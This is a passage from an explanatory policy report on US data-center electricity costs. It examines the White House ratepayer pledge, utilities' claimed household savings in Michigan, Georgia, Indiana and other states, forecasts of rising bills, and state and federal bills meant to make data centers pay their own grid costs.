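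The governors have more influence together, as they showed in January when all 13 backed the price cap, but each can still help decide who pays the charges that reach their state. If PJM bills an Ohio supplier for backstop capacity, state rules could require the supplier to recover the charge from the data centers whose growth caused it. Without such a rule, the supplier could pass part of the charge on to households.

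## Do households save? Company claims and the evidence on bills

On July 23, Trump said that "electricity bills for American families will actually come down," Boak and Daly reported. In support, the White House listed deals between utilities and data center companies that it said were saving customers billions of dollars. Very little of that money would lower household bills below their current level. Utilities use "savings" to mean at least four different things.

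### Four things called savings

For example, a household might pay $100 a month for electricity, of which $60 is base rates and $40 is fuel, storm repair and other charges.

| Kind of saving | What the utility compares | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bill | The new bill with the old one | The bill falls from $100 to $95 |
| Frozen base rate | The new base rate with the old one | The base rate stays at $60, other charges rise to $48, and the bill is $108 |
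| Smaller increase than forecast | The new bill with one the utility says it would otherwise have sent | The bill rises to $108 instead of $112 |
| Contribution to shared costs | What a data center pays with what it costs to serve | The data center pays $45 million a year more than its cost, and the effect on the bill depends on who gets the money |

A household can check a lower bill or a frozen base rate against its old bills, but it can't check a saving measured against a forecast increase. The forecast usually comes from the utility, and a larger one makes the saving look bigger. Regulators often approve less than utilities request. DTE Energy, which supplies electricity in southeastern Michigan, asked for a $574.1 million increase in its previous rate case and got $242 million, according to Planet Detroit (2026). If DTE had offered to settle for $400 million, it could have announced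 a saving of $174 million, while its customers would be paying $158 million a year more than regulators allowed.

A contribution to shared costs can pay for any of the other savings, but only if the commission passes the money on in rates. Otherwise the money can go toward new spending. In a leaflet for customers, DTE Energy answers "No" to whether data center money will end its rate requests, and says the money will "help pay for the investments DTE continues to make."

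### The deals the White House credited

The White House named deals in seven states. It claimed no dollar savings for Meta's deal in Louisiana or Crusoe's plant in Texas, so the table covers the other five states.

| Deal | Amount | Period | Who calculated it | What the regulator did | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTE and Google, Michigan | $1.7 billion | 20 years | DTE | Approved the contracts after a contested case | Filed March 2026, approved October 2026 |
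| DTE and Oracle, Michigan | About $300 million, apparently per year | 19-year contract | DTE | Approved the contracts without a contested case | December 2025 |
| NiSource with Amazon and Alphabet, Indiana | $1.4 billion | 15 years | NiSource | Approved the Amazon contract in June 2026 | Amazon, November 2025; Alphabet, April 2026 |
| Georgia Power | At least $556 million a year | 2029–2031 | Georgia Power, in an agreement with commission staff | Approved the agreement 5–0 | Rate freeze, July 2025; savings, December 2025 |
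| Entergy Mississippi and Amazon | About $2 billion | Not given by the White House | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Alliant and QTS, Wisconsin | No amount | Five-year rate freeze | — | Not given | Not given |

Latitude Media found that the deals it examined all predated the pledge. They did predate the pledge's July expansion, but two came after Google and the other companies signed on March 4. DTE filed its Google contracts on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Ties Data Center to 20-Year Power Deal, Solar Investment* (2026), and NiSource announced the Alphabet agreement in April. Google and DTE very likely began negotiating their 20-year deal before the signing, since DTE filed the contracts only 13 days later.

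The White House also counted the Google savings before Michigan's regulators approved the contracts on October 1, ten weeks after the event.

#### DTE, Google and Oracle

DTE expects the Google contracts to produce nearly $1.7 billion in "positive affordability benefits" for existing customers, Planet Detroit reported in March. That averages about $85 million a year over 20 years. If DTE's 2.3 million electric customers shared it equally, each would get about $3 a month.

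The period covered by the Oracle figure is less clear. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) puts the net benefit to other customers at about $300 million, by DTE's calculation, but gives no time period. DTE's leaflet says Oracle will contribute more than $300 million annually. Elsewhere, DTE Energy says the two data centers will contribute nearly $9 billion through 2045, which is possible only if the Oracle figure is annual.

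The commission approved the Oracle contracts without a contested case, in which other parties could have questioned DTE's evidence. It reasoned that the contracts would not raise other customers' rates or the cost of serving them. It also required DTE to cover any costs of serving the data center that it can't recover from Oracle's subsidiary. This protects customers against a loss, but it doesn't show they will save $300 million. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel asked to see the heavily redacted contracts and verify the claimed benefits. The commission refused every time, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again at MPSC* (2026).

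Google's contracts went through a contested case. The commission approved them unanimously, with an 80% minimum payment and a 15-year payment guarantee (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). Nessel has asked for a rehearing, partly over how the commission agreed to measure the benefit.

DTE compares costs and benefits over the whole 20 years, so other customers can lose money in some years as long as they come out ahead by the end. Nessel's office says the commission concedes that these customers will subsidize the data center from 2035 to 2038, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026).

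Suppose other customers gain $150 million a year for 16 years and lose $175 million a year for the other four, 2035 through 2038. They gain $2.4 billion and lose $700 million, which leaves them $1.7 billion ahead, so the contract passes DTE's test. But a family that lives in Detroit only during those four years would pay the subsidy and receive none of the gains.

It is reasonable to judge costs and benefits over many years, since a power plant built for a growing city can also cost its customers money at first, but the later gains are a forecast. Planet Detroit reported in September that DTE had told the commission it would present its analysis of the Google contracts' costs and benefits in future rate cases. Nessel argues that a 20-year test makes it difficult to challenge the costs until the contract ends.

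DTE has also offered not to file another rate request until at least 2028 if Oracle's data center opens by the end of 2027 and DTE receives "other regulatory approvals." Nessel called the offer "a ransom note." A DTE spokesperson replied that the company had never tied the pause to data center approvals.

The pause would also come after another increase. In April, DTE asked for $474.3 million, which would raise household rates by 9.7%. That would add about $11.60 a month to Michigan's average household electric bill, which was $119.31 in 2024. The increase is nearly four times the $3 a month from Google. The commission may well approve less. Nessel wants it to allow no more than $134.5 million, which would raise household rates by 2%, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Seeks to Slash DTE’s $474 Million Rate Hike Request* (2026).

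#### Georgia Power

Georgia's savings come from two separate agreements, which the White House treated as one. In July 2025 the state commission froze base rates, excluding fuel and storm costs, through at least the end of 2028 (Georgia Power, 2025). The second agreement, from December 2025, covers 2029 to 2031. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) describes it as going "beyond the existing rate freeze that is in place through the end of 2028."

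The White House's mistaken "through 2029" may have come from Georgia Power's website, where the company says it "froze rates until 2029." That is correct if it means until the start of 2029.

In the December agreement, Georgia Power promised to set up its 2028 rate case so that extra revenue from large customers provides at least $556 million a year in benefits. Georgia Power's release *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) puts this at $8.50 a month, or $102 a year, for a typical household. Three years at $556 million comes to $1.67 billion, which is probably where the White House got its "more than $1.7 billion." If so, the Georgia savings that the White House said the pledge was "already delivering" will not start before 2029.

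The commission calls the $8.50 "downward pressure," which is more accurate than "savings." If Georgia Power's costs would otherwise add $20 a month to a household's bill in 2029, the bill will rise by $11.50 instead. A later agreement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission raises the amount to at least $15 a month if the commission approves enough contracts with large customers to cover the new power plants. On its website, the company calls this a "discount" of about $180 a year and does not mention the condition.

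Georgia's regulators still tested this claim more thoroughly than Michigan's tested Oracle's. The commission's staff objected in testimony that Georgia Power wanted to add 9,885 MW of supply without signed contracts for all the data centers it expected. The company then agreed to absorb the cost in 2029, 2030 and 2031 if those customers don't come.

The freeze is harder to value. Georgia Power told commission staff that without the freeze it could ask for up to $2.6 billion over three years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Regulators approve plan for Georgia Power to freeze base rates through 2028* (2025). The company never filed that request, so nobody knows how much the commission would have allowed.

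Critics called Georgia Power's rate freeze a freeze in name only because the company could still charge customers for storm damage, according to Bryan County News' *PSC approves Georgia Power rate freeze*. The freeze does exclude storm costs, but in May 2026 Georgia Power cut the typical household's overall bill by about $50 a year. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) ruled on fuel and storm costs that month, so lower fuel charges probably outweighed the storm costs. This is the clearest example of a lower bill in the five states, and the savings apparently came from charges that the freeze doesn't cover.

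#### Indiana, Mississippi and Wisconsin

NiSource, which owns the northern Indiana utility NIPSCO, has twice raised its estimate of how much its data center deals will save customers. In November 2025, NIPSCO expected its 15-year Amazon deal to save them about $1 billion, Utility Dive reported. In April 2026, after adding Alphabet and speeding up service to Amazon, NiSource projected savings of $1.25 billion, or $90 to $115 a year per household, according to RTTNews' *NiSource signs long term energy deals with Alphabet and Amazon*. By June the estimate was $1.4 billion.

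Customers will receive the money as credits on their bills. Households can check a credit more easily than a claim that their bills rose less than forecast, because they can see the credit's amount. But a credit doesn't guarantee a lower bill. If a household gets a $100 credit in a year when its other charges rise by $150, it still pays $50 more.

A separate company called GenCo will own the plants that serve the data centers, which should keep most of the plants' cost out of NIPSCO's rates. The separation matters because GenCo plans two gas plants with a combined 2,600 MW, more than the roughly 2,300 MW that NIPSCO expects all its other customers to need in 2028.

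Indiana's regulator approved the Amazon contract and a related settlement on June 17. But NiSource attributes the $1.4 billion to its "broader data center strategy," so the approval doesn't confirm the whole amount.

The White House puts the customer benefits of Entergy's agreement with Amazon in Mississippi at about $2 billion, and its wording suggests that this includes what Amazon pays for its own power lines. If so, part of the total isn't a saving for anyone else. A company that spends $500 million on lines that only its data center needs spares other customers that cost, but their bills are no lower than if the company had never come.

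The White House says Alliant's agreements with QTS and other developers support a five-year rate freeze in Wisconsin. It doesn't claim a dollar amount of savings or say how much of the freeze the agreements pay for. Without the data centers, Alliant might have needed a large rate increase or none at all.

### Why bills can rise anyway

By July 23, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026, according to Latitude Media. Regulators will probably approve less. But some of the same utilities were announcing savings from data centers. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that "the rhetoric doesn't always match reality" and that he often sees utilities do both.

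Both can be true because a data center deal doesn't affect most of the costs that push up rates. Utilities have to repair storm damage, replace old equipment, strengthen lines against bad weather and pay for fuel. New factories and electric vehicles also add costs.

The Michigan Public Service Commission, for example, approved a DTE rate increase of $217.4 million in January 2025 and another of $242.4 million in February 2026. According to T&D World's *Michigan PUC Approves Additional $242.4 Million for DTE Electric Investments*, the spending approved in the second case included $200 million for inspecting and replacing poles and the equipment on them, along with a five-year tree-trimming cycle, which DTE would need with or without Google.

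Suppose the hypothetical utility gains a new data center that pays $45 million more than it costs to serve. The utility's other customers pay $1 billion a year, and their costs rise for unrelated reasons.

| | Effect on what other customers pay |
| --- | --- |
| Storm repair | $30 million more |
| Fuel | $40 million more |
| Replacing old lines | $30 million more |
| Data center's contribution | $45 million less |
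| Total | $55 million more (+5.5%) |

The utility can truthfully say that the data center saved its customers $45 million, but a household that used to pay $1,642 a year will still pay about $90 more. Without the data center, the increase would have been about $164.

This explanation is convenient for utilities because they can blame every increase on trees and storms. Some grid spending is for data centers, and the public can't always tell how much. In DTE's latest rate case, Nessel's office asked whether the company's way of dividing costs would prevent cost shifting. DTE objected that the term "cost shifting" was unclear and ambiguous. Yet DTE assures customers in its leaflet that Michigan's rules prevent households from subsidizing data centers.

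### What the studies measure

Research on past rates mostly favors the companies. The few quantitative studies that E3 reviewed found no evidence of systematic cost shifting, which fits the industry's argument that growth can lower average rates.

Such studies typically compare places where demand grew quickly with places where it didn't. If rates rose less in the fast-growing places, growth may have held them down, or low rates may have attracted the growth, since data centers look for cheap power and utilities with spare capacity. Average rates can also fall while household rates rise. If a utility sells a lot more power to data centers at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, its average price drops even if the household rate rises from 18 cents to 19.

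Some costs have clearly reached other customers. A blog post by Draves, a student research assistant at the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, reports that customers in seven PJM states are covering $4.4 billion in transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024. That figure leaves out offsetting revenue, so it doesn't show whether those customers lost money overall. Still, a finding of no systematic cost shift offers little comfort to customers in those states.

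#### A projection for 2030

The most widely quoted forecast comes from ICF, a consulting and technology services company. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, ICF projects that residential rates will rise by 15 to 40% by 2030 and could double at some utilities by 2050. They add the condition that states adopt no new tariff structures. Boak and Daly give the same range without the condition and apply it to monthly bills.

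A household's bill depends on how much electricity it uses as well as its rate. If its rate rises by 15% but it uses 5% less electricity, its bill rises by about 9%. If its usage stays the same, ICF's range would add about $21 to $57 a month to the 2024 national average bill of $142.16.

Residential electricity prices rose 27% from 2021 to 2025. If ICF measures its projected increase from 2025, the low end would be a much slower rise than that and the high end a little faster.

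ICF's projection assumes the absence of the tariffs that the companies promised to negotiate and that many commissions have since approved, so it isn't a forecast of rates under the pledge. If those tariffs work, rates should rise less than ICF projects. The projection is more useful as an estimate of how much rates could rise without them.

#### One utility in 2030

Synapse Energy Economics studied how the commission's method of dividing costs affects household bills, looking only at DTE. It estimated that the method most favorable to households would save each of them $99 (in 2024 dollars) in 2030 for every 1,000 MW of new data centers. That comes to $206 million for all of DTE's residential customers.

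The $99 is an estimate of what a regulatory choice is worth, not a prediction that bills will rise or fall by that amount. It is the best case for households, since the commission might choose a method in the middle. DTE claims that Google's data center, which is the same size, will bring all its customers a combined benefit averaging $85 million a year. The choice of method could be worth more than twice that to households alone.

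DTE expects Oracle's 1,383 MW data center as well as Google's, so the choice matters more than it would for 1,000 MW alone. Lee Shaver, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Planet Detroit that DTE's argument about spreading fixed costs is "true in theory," but that the cost of serving a data center could cancel the savings.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a utility still has spare capacity or has to build, usually at today's high prices.

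DTE may be crossing that line between its first large data center and its second. Its chief executive, Joi Harris, said in October 2025 that Oracle's would need no additional fossil fuel generation, but that each further 1,000 MW data center could require a new gas plant. DTE's estimated benefits fit that account:

- **Oracle:** about $300 million a year for 1,383 MW, or roughly $217,000 per megawatt.
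- **Google:** $85 million a year for 1,000 MW, or $85,000 per megawatt.

A drop of about 60% is what we would expect if Oracle took most of the cheap capacity, though the contracts differ in other ways and DTE may have calculated the two figures differently. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists concluded from DTE's filings that the utility will need more generation by 2033, two years before the period in which Nessel says other customers will subsidize Google. In August, DTE said it would seek approval for two gas plants totaling 2,100 MW, partly to replace coal.

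Georgia has changed even faster. In January 2022, Georgia Power identified no significant growth from data centers in its long-term plan. A year later its forecast had changed dramatically, according to an order of the Georgia Public Service Commission. By the end of 2025 the company had approval for nearly 10,000 MW of new supply.

Studies of rates before that building boom and forecasts of rates after it can therefore both be right, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Georgia's freeze falls between those periods, because new customers are already helping to pay for the existing grid, but many of the plants approved for them will not enter base rates until the freeze ends. Georgia Power will have to bring those costs to the commission in its 2028 rate case, when households will learn whether the promised $8.50 or $15 a month is enough to offset them.

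## What would make the promises binding

To bind a utility or a data center company, a promise has to become part of a rate, a contract, a commission order or a law, and a governor controls only some of the steps involved. Georgia Power, for example, must keep its base rates frozen through 2028 because the state's Public Service Commission approved the freeze. Governor Kemp's signature on the White House pledge imposed no such duty on anyone.

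### What the addendum asks of a governor

In the White House text, the addendum is a single sentence that gives the governors the aim of protecting consumers and also of "developing the infrastructure needed to maintain America's economic and technological leadership." A governor who vetoed a strict ratepayer bill because developers threatened to build elsewhere could cite that second aim and claim to have kept the promise.

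Taken literally, the governors' promise to act "to the greatest extent possible" would commit each governor to using every power of the office that affects electric bills.

| Power | How a governor could use it | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing laws | Ask for a ban on shifting data center costs to other customers | Legislators have to pass it |
| Signing or vetoing bills | Sign a ratepayer bill, or veto one that weakens protections | Legislators can override a veto |
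| Appointing commissioners, in some states | Choose people who want data centers to pay their costs | Commissioners decide each case themselves |
| Setting terms for tax breaks | Make companies pay for their power plants and lines | A company can give up the tax break |
| Ordering a rate | None | The commission or the utility's own board decides |

Abbott can choose Texas's utility commissioners and tell them what to study, but the commission still has to hold a proceeding and issue the order. Twyman therefore overstates governors' power in writing that some "manage" the commissions that set electricity prices.

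The companies' "guarantee" in Trump's March proclamation is a much stronger promise than the addendum because it covers the result, not just the effort. Suppose data centers in Virginia push up PJM's capacity price and a household in Columbus pays $110 more a year. If the companies guaranteed no increase, they have broken their word. DeWine, who has no power over PJM's auctions, could still have kept his promise in the addendum.

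The proclamation doesn't make the guarantee enforceable either. Its operative part has two short paragraphs, one declaring the pledge to be national policy and the other recording that seven companies "have accepted the terms." The White House assigned no agency a task and set no consequence for breaking a promise.

The pledge includes no penalty, no reporting duty and no auditor. The law firm Perkins Coie concluded in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that the main ways to enforce the March version are "reputational and political." But a company's reputation suffers only if people can see that it broke its word. To check a single data center, an outsider would need to know how much power it uses, what it costs to serve and what it pays. No signer has to publish any of these figures, and utilities in Michigan and Louisiana have kept contract terms confidential.

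Three weeks after the March signing, Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren asked the federal Energy Information Administration for annual reports on data centers' energy use, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Those reports would supply the first of the three figures.

### South Carolina

South Carolina already had some protections when Governor McMaster signed the addendum. Its general rule is that each customer class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. A 2025 state law, the Energy Security Act, allows certain special rates for economic development. For the largest projects, regulators must find that the parties have taken steps to "avoid or reduce" cross-subsidization (cost shifts) and that the agreement benefits the utility system as a whole. AARP warns that "avoid or reduce" may not completely ban cost shifts.

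Two bills would go further. H. 5215 would prohibit a utility from charging any other class of customers for the costs a large customer adds. S. 867, the Data Center Development Act, is mainly a permitting and regulatory bill. It would have the Public Service Commission review data center rates, contracts and methods of dividing costs, and it says operators should bear "reasonable" infrastructure costs.

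The differences in wording could be worth a lot of money. At the invented utility described earlier, the data center adds $200 million to yearly costs and would pay $109 million at the ordinary average price. The amounts in the middle two rows are examples of what a commission might accept.

| Standard | Data center pays | Other customers cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average price | $109 million | $91 million |
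| "Avoid or reduce" the cost shift | $150 million | $50 million |
| Pay "reasonable" infrastructure costs | $180 million | $20 million |
| No incremental cost to other classes | $200 million | nothing |

In the second row, the utility has reduced the cost shift by $41 million, so the agreement could pass that part of the 2025 law's test. It would still fall well short of the pledge, under which the company should pay the full cost.

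H. 5215 would also require commission-approved contracts, financial security and minimum payments for at least 20 years, six years longer than Virginia's contracts. If a data center left after 20 years, half the cost of a substation that the utility pays off over 40 years would still be unpaid. Enforcing the ban would also require someone to work out which costs are incremental. A utility that wanted a new transmission line anyway could attribute little of its cost to the data center and still comply.

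Neither bill had become law by August 5, two weeks after McMaster signed. A Senate committee had reported S. 867 favorably in April, but the bill had gone no further, and H. 5215 was still in a House committee. South Carolina's two-year legislative session ends in 2026, so supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that didn't pass. McMaster could not run again and leaves office in January, so a new governor, whose name is not on the addendum, will decide whether to sign or veto the next version.

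Even a commission order would not cover everyone in the state. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility that the White House lists as a supporter, sets its own rates. Its customers would need a decision from its board or a law that applies to the utility.

### What signers' states have done since July 23

The main official actions in signers' states since the July event grew out of work that was already under way.

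| State | Action | Date | Begun before July 23? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Regulators' list of steps to protect households | Published July 24 | Yes, Abbott asked for it on June 10 |
| Ohio | Commission order on separate auctions for data centers that return to AEP Ohio's default service | August 5 | Almost certainly |
| Louisiana | Conditions for the data center tax exemption | Proposal due in late September | Yes, under Landry's June 25 order |
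| Louisiana | Commission decision on seven more gas plants for Meta | Due December 16 | Yes, Entergy and Meta announced the plan in March |
| Texas | Commission review of how the state divides grid costs | Due December 31 | Yes, under a 2025 law |

Ohio's order is the most useful of these for household bills because AEP Ohio has to follow it. It came 13 days after DeWine's signature appeared on the pledge. Utility commissions rarely open and decide a case that fast, so this one probably began before the pledge. Louisiana's December decision could help or hurt households, depending on what the commission requires of Meta.

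According to the law firm Pillsbury, Texas's commission also let ERCOT proceed with a first group of large connection requests, known as Batch Zero, under modified procedures while it verified them. This step addresses which projects are real more than who pays. Pillsbury sees Texas moving toward the same basic requirements as California and New York, whose governors did not sign. In July, Castor gave the House committee Virginia, Minnesota, Kansas and Florida as examples of states that were already acting. None of their governors signed either.

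The lack of new laws is partly due to legislative calendars. The governors of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas all signed, but their legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their first regular chance to pass a law after the signing is in 2027. If those sessions end without a ratepayer bill, the governors will have a harder time arguing that they did everything possible.

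Georgia will get another chance then too. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the bill that failed there in 2026 would have controlled the rates regular customers pay and protected them if a utility built for data centers that never came or soon left. Georgia's two-year legislative session has ended, so supporters would need a new bill in the session that starts in January 2027. Kemp's successor would decide whether to sign it.

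Governors who want to act can use existing tools. *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026), a staff report by New Mexico's utility regulator, the Public Regulation Commission, describes large-load tariffs as the "most potent" of the available tools for protecting customers from the cost of failed projects. It also lists a simple way to close one loophole, a clause that adds together the demand of a company and its affiliates. Without that clause, a developer could avoid a tariff with a 100 MW threshold by setting up two companies with 60 MW each.

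### The House bill

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, was the most direct attempt to turn the pledge into federal law, though it would do so only in a weak sense. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* quotes Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican and one of the bill's two sponsors, as saying it "codifies" the pledge.

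The bill would amend a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which contains a list of standards that states have to consider. H.R. 9340 would add one to the list. Under the new standard, a data center with peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site or campus would pay the full cost of any power plant, transmission line or local upgrade needed to serve it. It would also provide financial assurances, according to BTW Media. The process would then have three steps:

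1. Within a year of the bill's enactment, each state commission starts considering the standard. Utilities outside state regulation, such as many city utilities and cooperatives, have to do the same.
2. Within two years, they finish.
3. They adopt the standard or decline to.

A commission that adopted the standard would charge the hypothetical data center the full $200 million. A commission could also comply with the law by holding hearings, rejecting the standard and continuing to charge $109 million. If Congress had passed the bill in September 2026, a state could have taken until the fall of 2028 to decide.

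The size threshold also matters, because a 90 MW data center would fall outside the federal standard even though Virginia's tariff starts at 25 MW and Oregon's law at 20 MW.

The House committee approved the bill 52–0 on July 21, after narrowing it to data centers over the industry's objection. The full House passed it 417–3 on September 16. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, judged that it would "largely reinforce" states' existing move to large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

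The bill then stalled in the Senate. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican with a similar bill, asked the Senate to pass it without a roll call, but another senator objected. On September 30 a vote to take up the bill failed 57–43, short of the 60 votes needed, even though four Democrats supported it. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who called the bill "toothless" and wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim." The Republican leader, John Thune, called it "common sense" and accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election.

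Both descriptions of the bill are accurate. It would have prompted states that had done nothing to hold a hearing, with little burden on anyone. It also would have let members of Congress tell voters they had acted without changing any electricity rates. H.R. 9340 was still stalled after the September vote, and it expires when the current Congress ends in early January.

### The law Congress passed in November

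Husted told the Senate in September that "no other options remain" for lowering electricity prices. Seven weeks later the Senate passed a stronger measure as part of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill to speed up permits for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The vote was 62–33, with Schumer and 14 other Democrats in favor, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Trump signed the bill on December 3.

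The new law requires AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add, according to a summary in the Associated Press's *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). More detailed accounts suggest a narrower requirement. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, quotes Bloomberg, which describes a duty to pay for grid upgrades, and an Earthjustice analysis, which refers to new transmission rates reflecting data centers' full costs. If those accounts are right, the law mainly makes the pledge's second commitment binding and leaves most of the cost of power plants to states and utilities.

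Transmission is still a large expense. In the earlier example, a utility spends $100 million a year on transmission upgrades for a 500 MW data center, in a zone where the existing system costs $400 million.

| Transmission rate | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone pays the same price per megawatt | $45 million | $455 million |
| The data center pays the full cost of its upgrades | $100 million | $400 million |

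The second row is close to what the companies promised in March, and FERC's June orders would not have required it. A state commission would still have to make sure that the utility charged the $100 million to the data center and not to its other customers.

Congress may soon weaken the requirement. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed S. 5848, which would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. The House is likely to vote on December 8 and needs a two-thirds majority to pass it.

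An exemption for a phone company's equipment would cost other customers little. The dispute is over how much else would qualify. Earthjustice says the exemption's scope is uncertain but could include all cloud services and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Johnson, who campaigns on climate policy in a blog, calls it a major loophole. A broad reading would cover much of the business of Microsoft, Google, Oracle and OpenAI, four of the seven companies that signed the pledge in March. Only the pledge would then keep those four from paying the lower transmission rate.

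### Whether a voluntary pledge helps

The best argument for the pledge is that it changed what politicians and companies were willing to say. Less than six months before the March signing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a 16-page directive on connecting data centers faster. Klaus and MacCarthy point out that it never used the word "ratepayer." By spring, House energy committee chairman Brett Guthrie was saying Republicans "want to put [the pledge] into statute." The bill that followed was weak, but it kept the subject before Congress until a stronger requirement passed.

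It is hard to know how much of this the pledge caused. On February 11, three weeks before the companies signed, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to protect ratepayers from data center costs. Electricity prices were rising, and voters had just elected many Democrats who promised to clamp down on data centers. Congress might well have acted without the pledge.

The pledge may be more useful in rate cases. According to Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power*, consumer advocates could cite it as evidence of how the industry itself thinks costs should be divided, and a commission could use it as a benchmark even for a developer that never signed. An advocate could argue, for example, that a company that signed should pay more than Virginia's minimum charge.

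The company could reply that it promised to pay the rates it negotiates, and the commission would still have to base its decision on evidence about costs. A company can also cite the pledge in its own favor. Perkins Coie notes that the text doesn't define new supply, so existing contracts for plants under construction might arguably count as new supply. An advocate who relies on the pledge could therefore have to argue about what it means.

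For states that have done little, Klaus and MacCarthy want legislatures to set the policy and direct commissions to carry it out. They suggest that NARUC or an independent body write a model tariff. A governor's signature on the pledge could help, since a legislator who sponsors such a bill can ask the governor to keep a public promise. The record since July is too short to show whether this works.

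Critics worry that the pledge will replace binding rules. A governor asked why the state has no law can point to the pledge, and a company can tell legislators that it already pays its own power costs. There is little evidence that this has happened. States approved tariffs at a record pace in 2025, before the pledge existed, and kept approving them afterward. Senate Democrats rejected a bill modeled on the pledge because it was voluntary, and then 15 of them voted for a binding requirement. The risk is greater in states where the pledge is the only commitment and nobody is pressing for a rule.

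Voluntary promises can also go further than any regulator has. Anthropic, an AI company that was not among the March signers, said in February that it would cover 100% of the electricity price increases consumers face from its data centers, Renshaw and Kearney reported for Reuters. That promise is broader than the five commitments because it seems to include regional power prices.

Taken literally, the promise could be very expensive. In the capacity market example, 6,500 MW of data centers raised other customers' costs by $4.5 billion a year. A company responsible for 500 MW of that would owe those customers roughly $350 million a year, more than six times the $55 million it would pay for its own capacity. Someone would have to calculate the increase and find a way to return the money. Nobody could sue over a promise a spokesperson made on social media. Commissions have good reason to prefer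 a smaller obligation they can collect.

Ari Peskoe of Harvard proposed a stricter test a week before the March signing. Peskoe told Reuters that the pledge would be "meaningless" until utilities had filed contracts with their regulators that assign data centers all the costs of serving them. "Meaningless" is too strong if an advocate can use the pledge to win better terms, but those contracts are the right documents for checking whether households are safe.

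It's unclear whether the best-known contracts protect other customers from paying for data centers' power. Michigan's attorney general says other customers will subsidize Google's data center for four years. Outsiders can't fully check Entergy's deal with Meta or Equinix's contract in Georgia because the companies haven't disclosed key terms.

Peskoe expected the test to be hardest to meet in PJM, where utilities were already spending tens of billions of dollars on projects for data centers and spreading the cost across 13 states.
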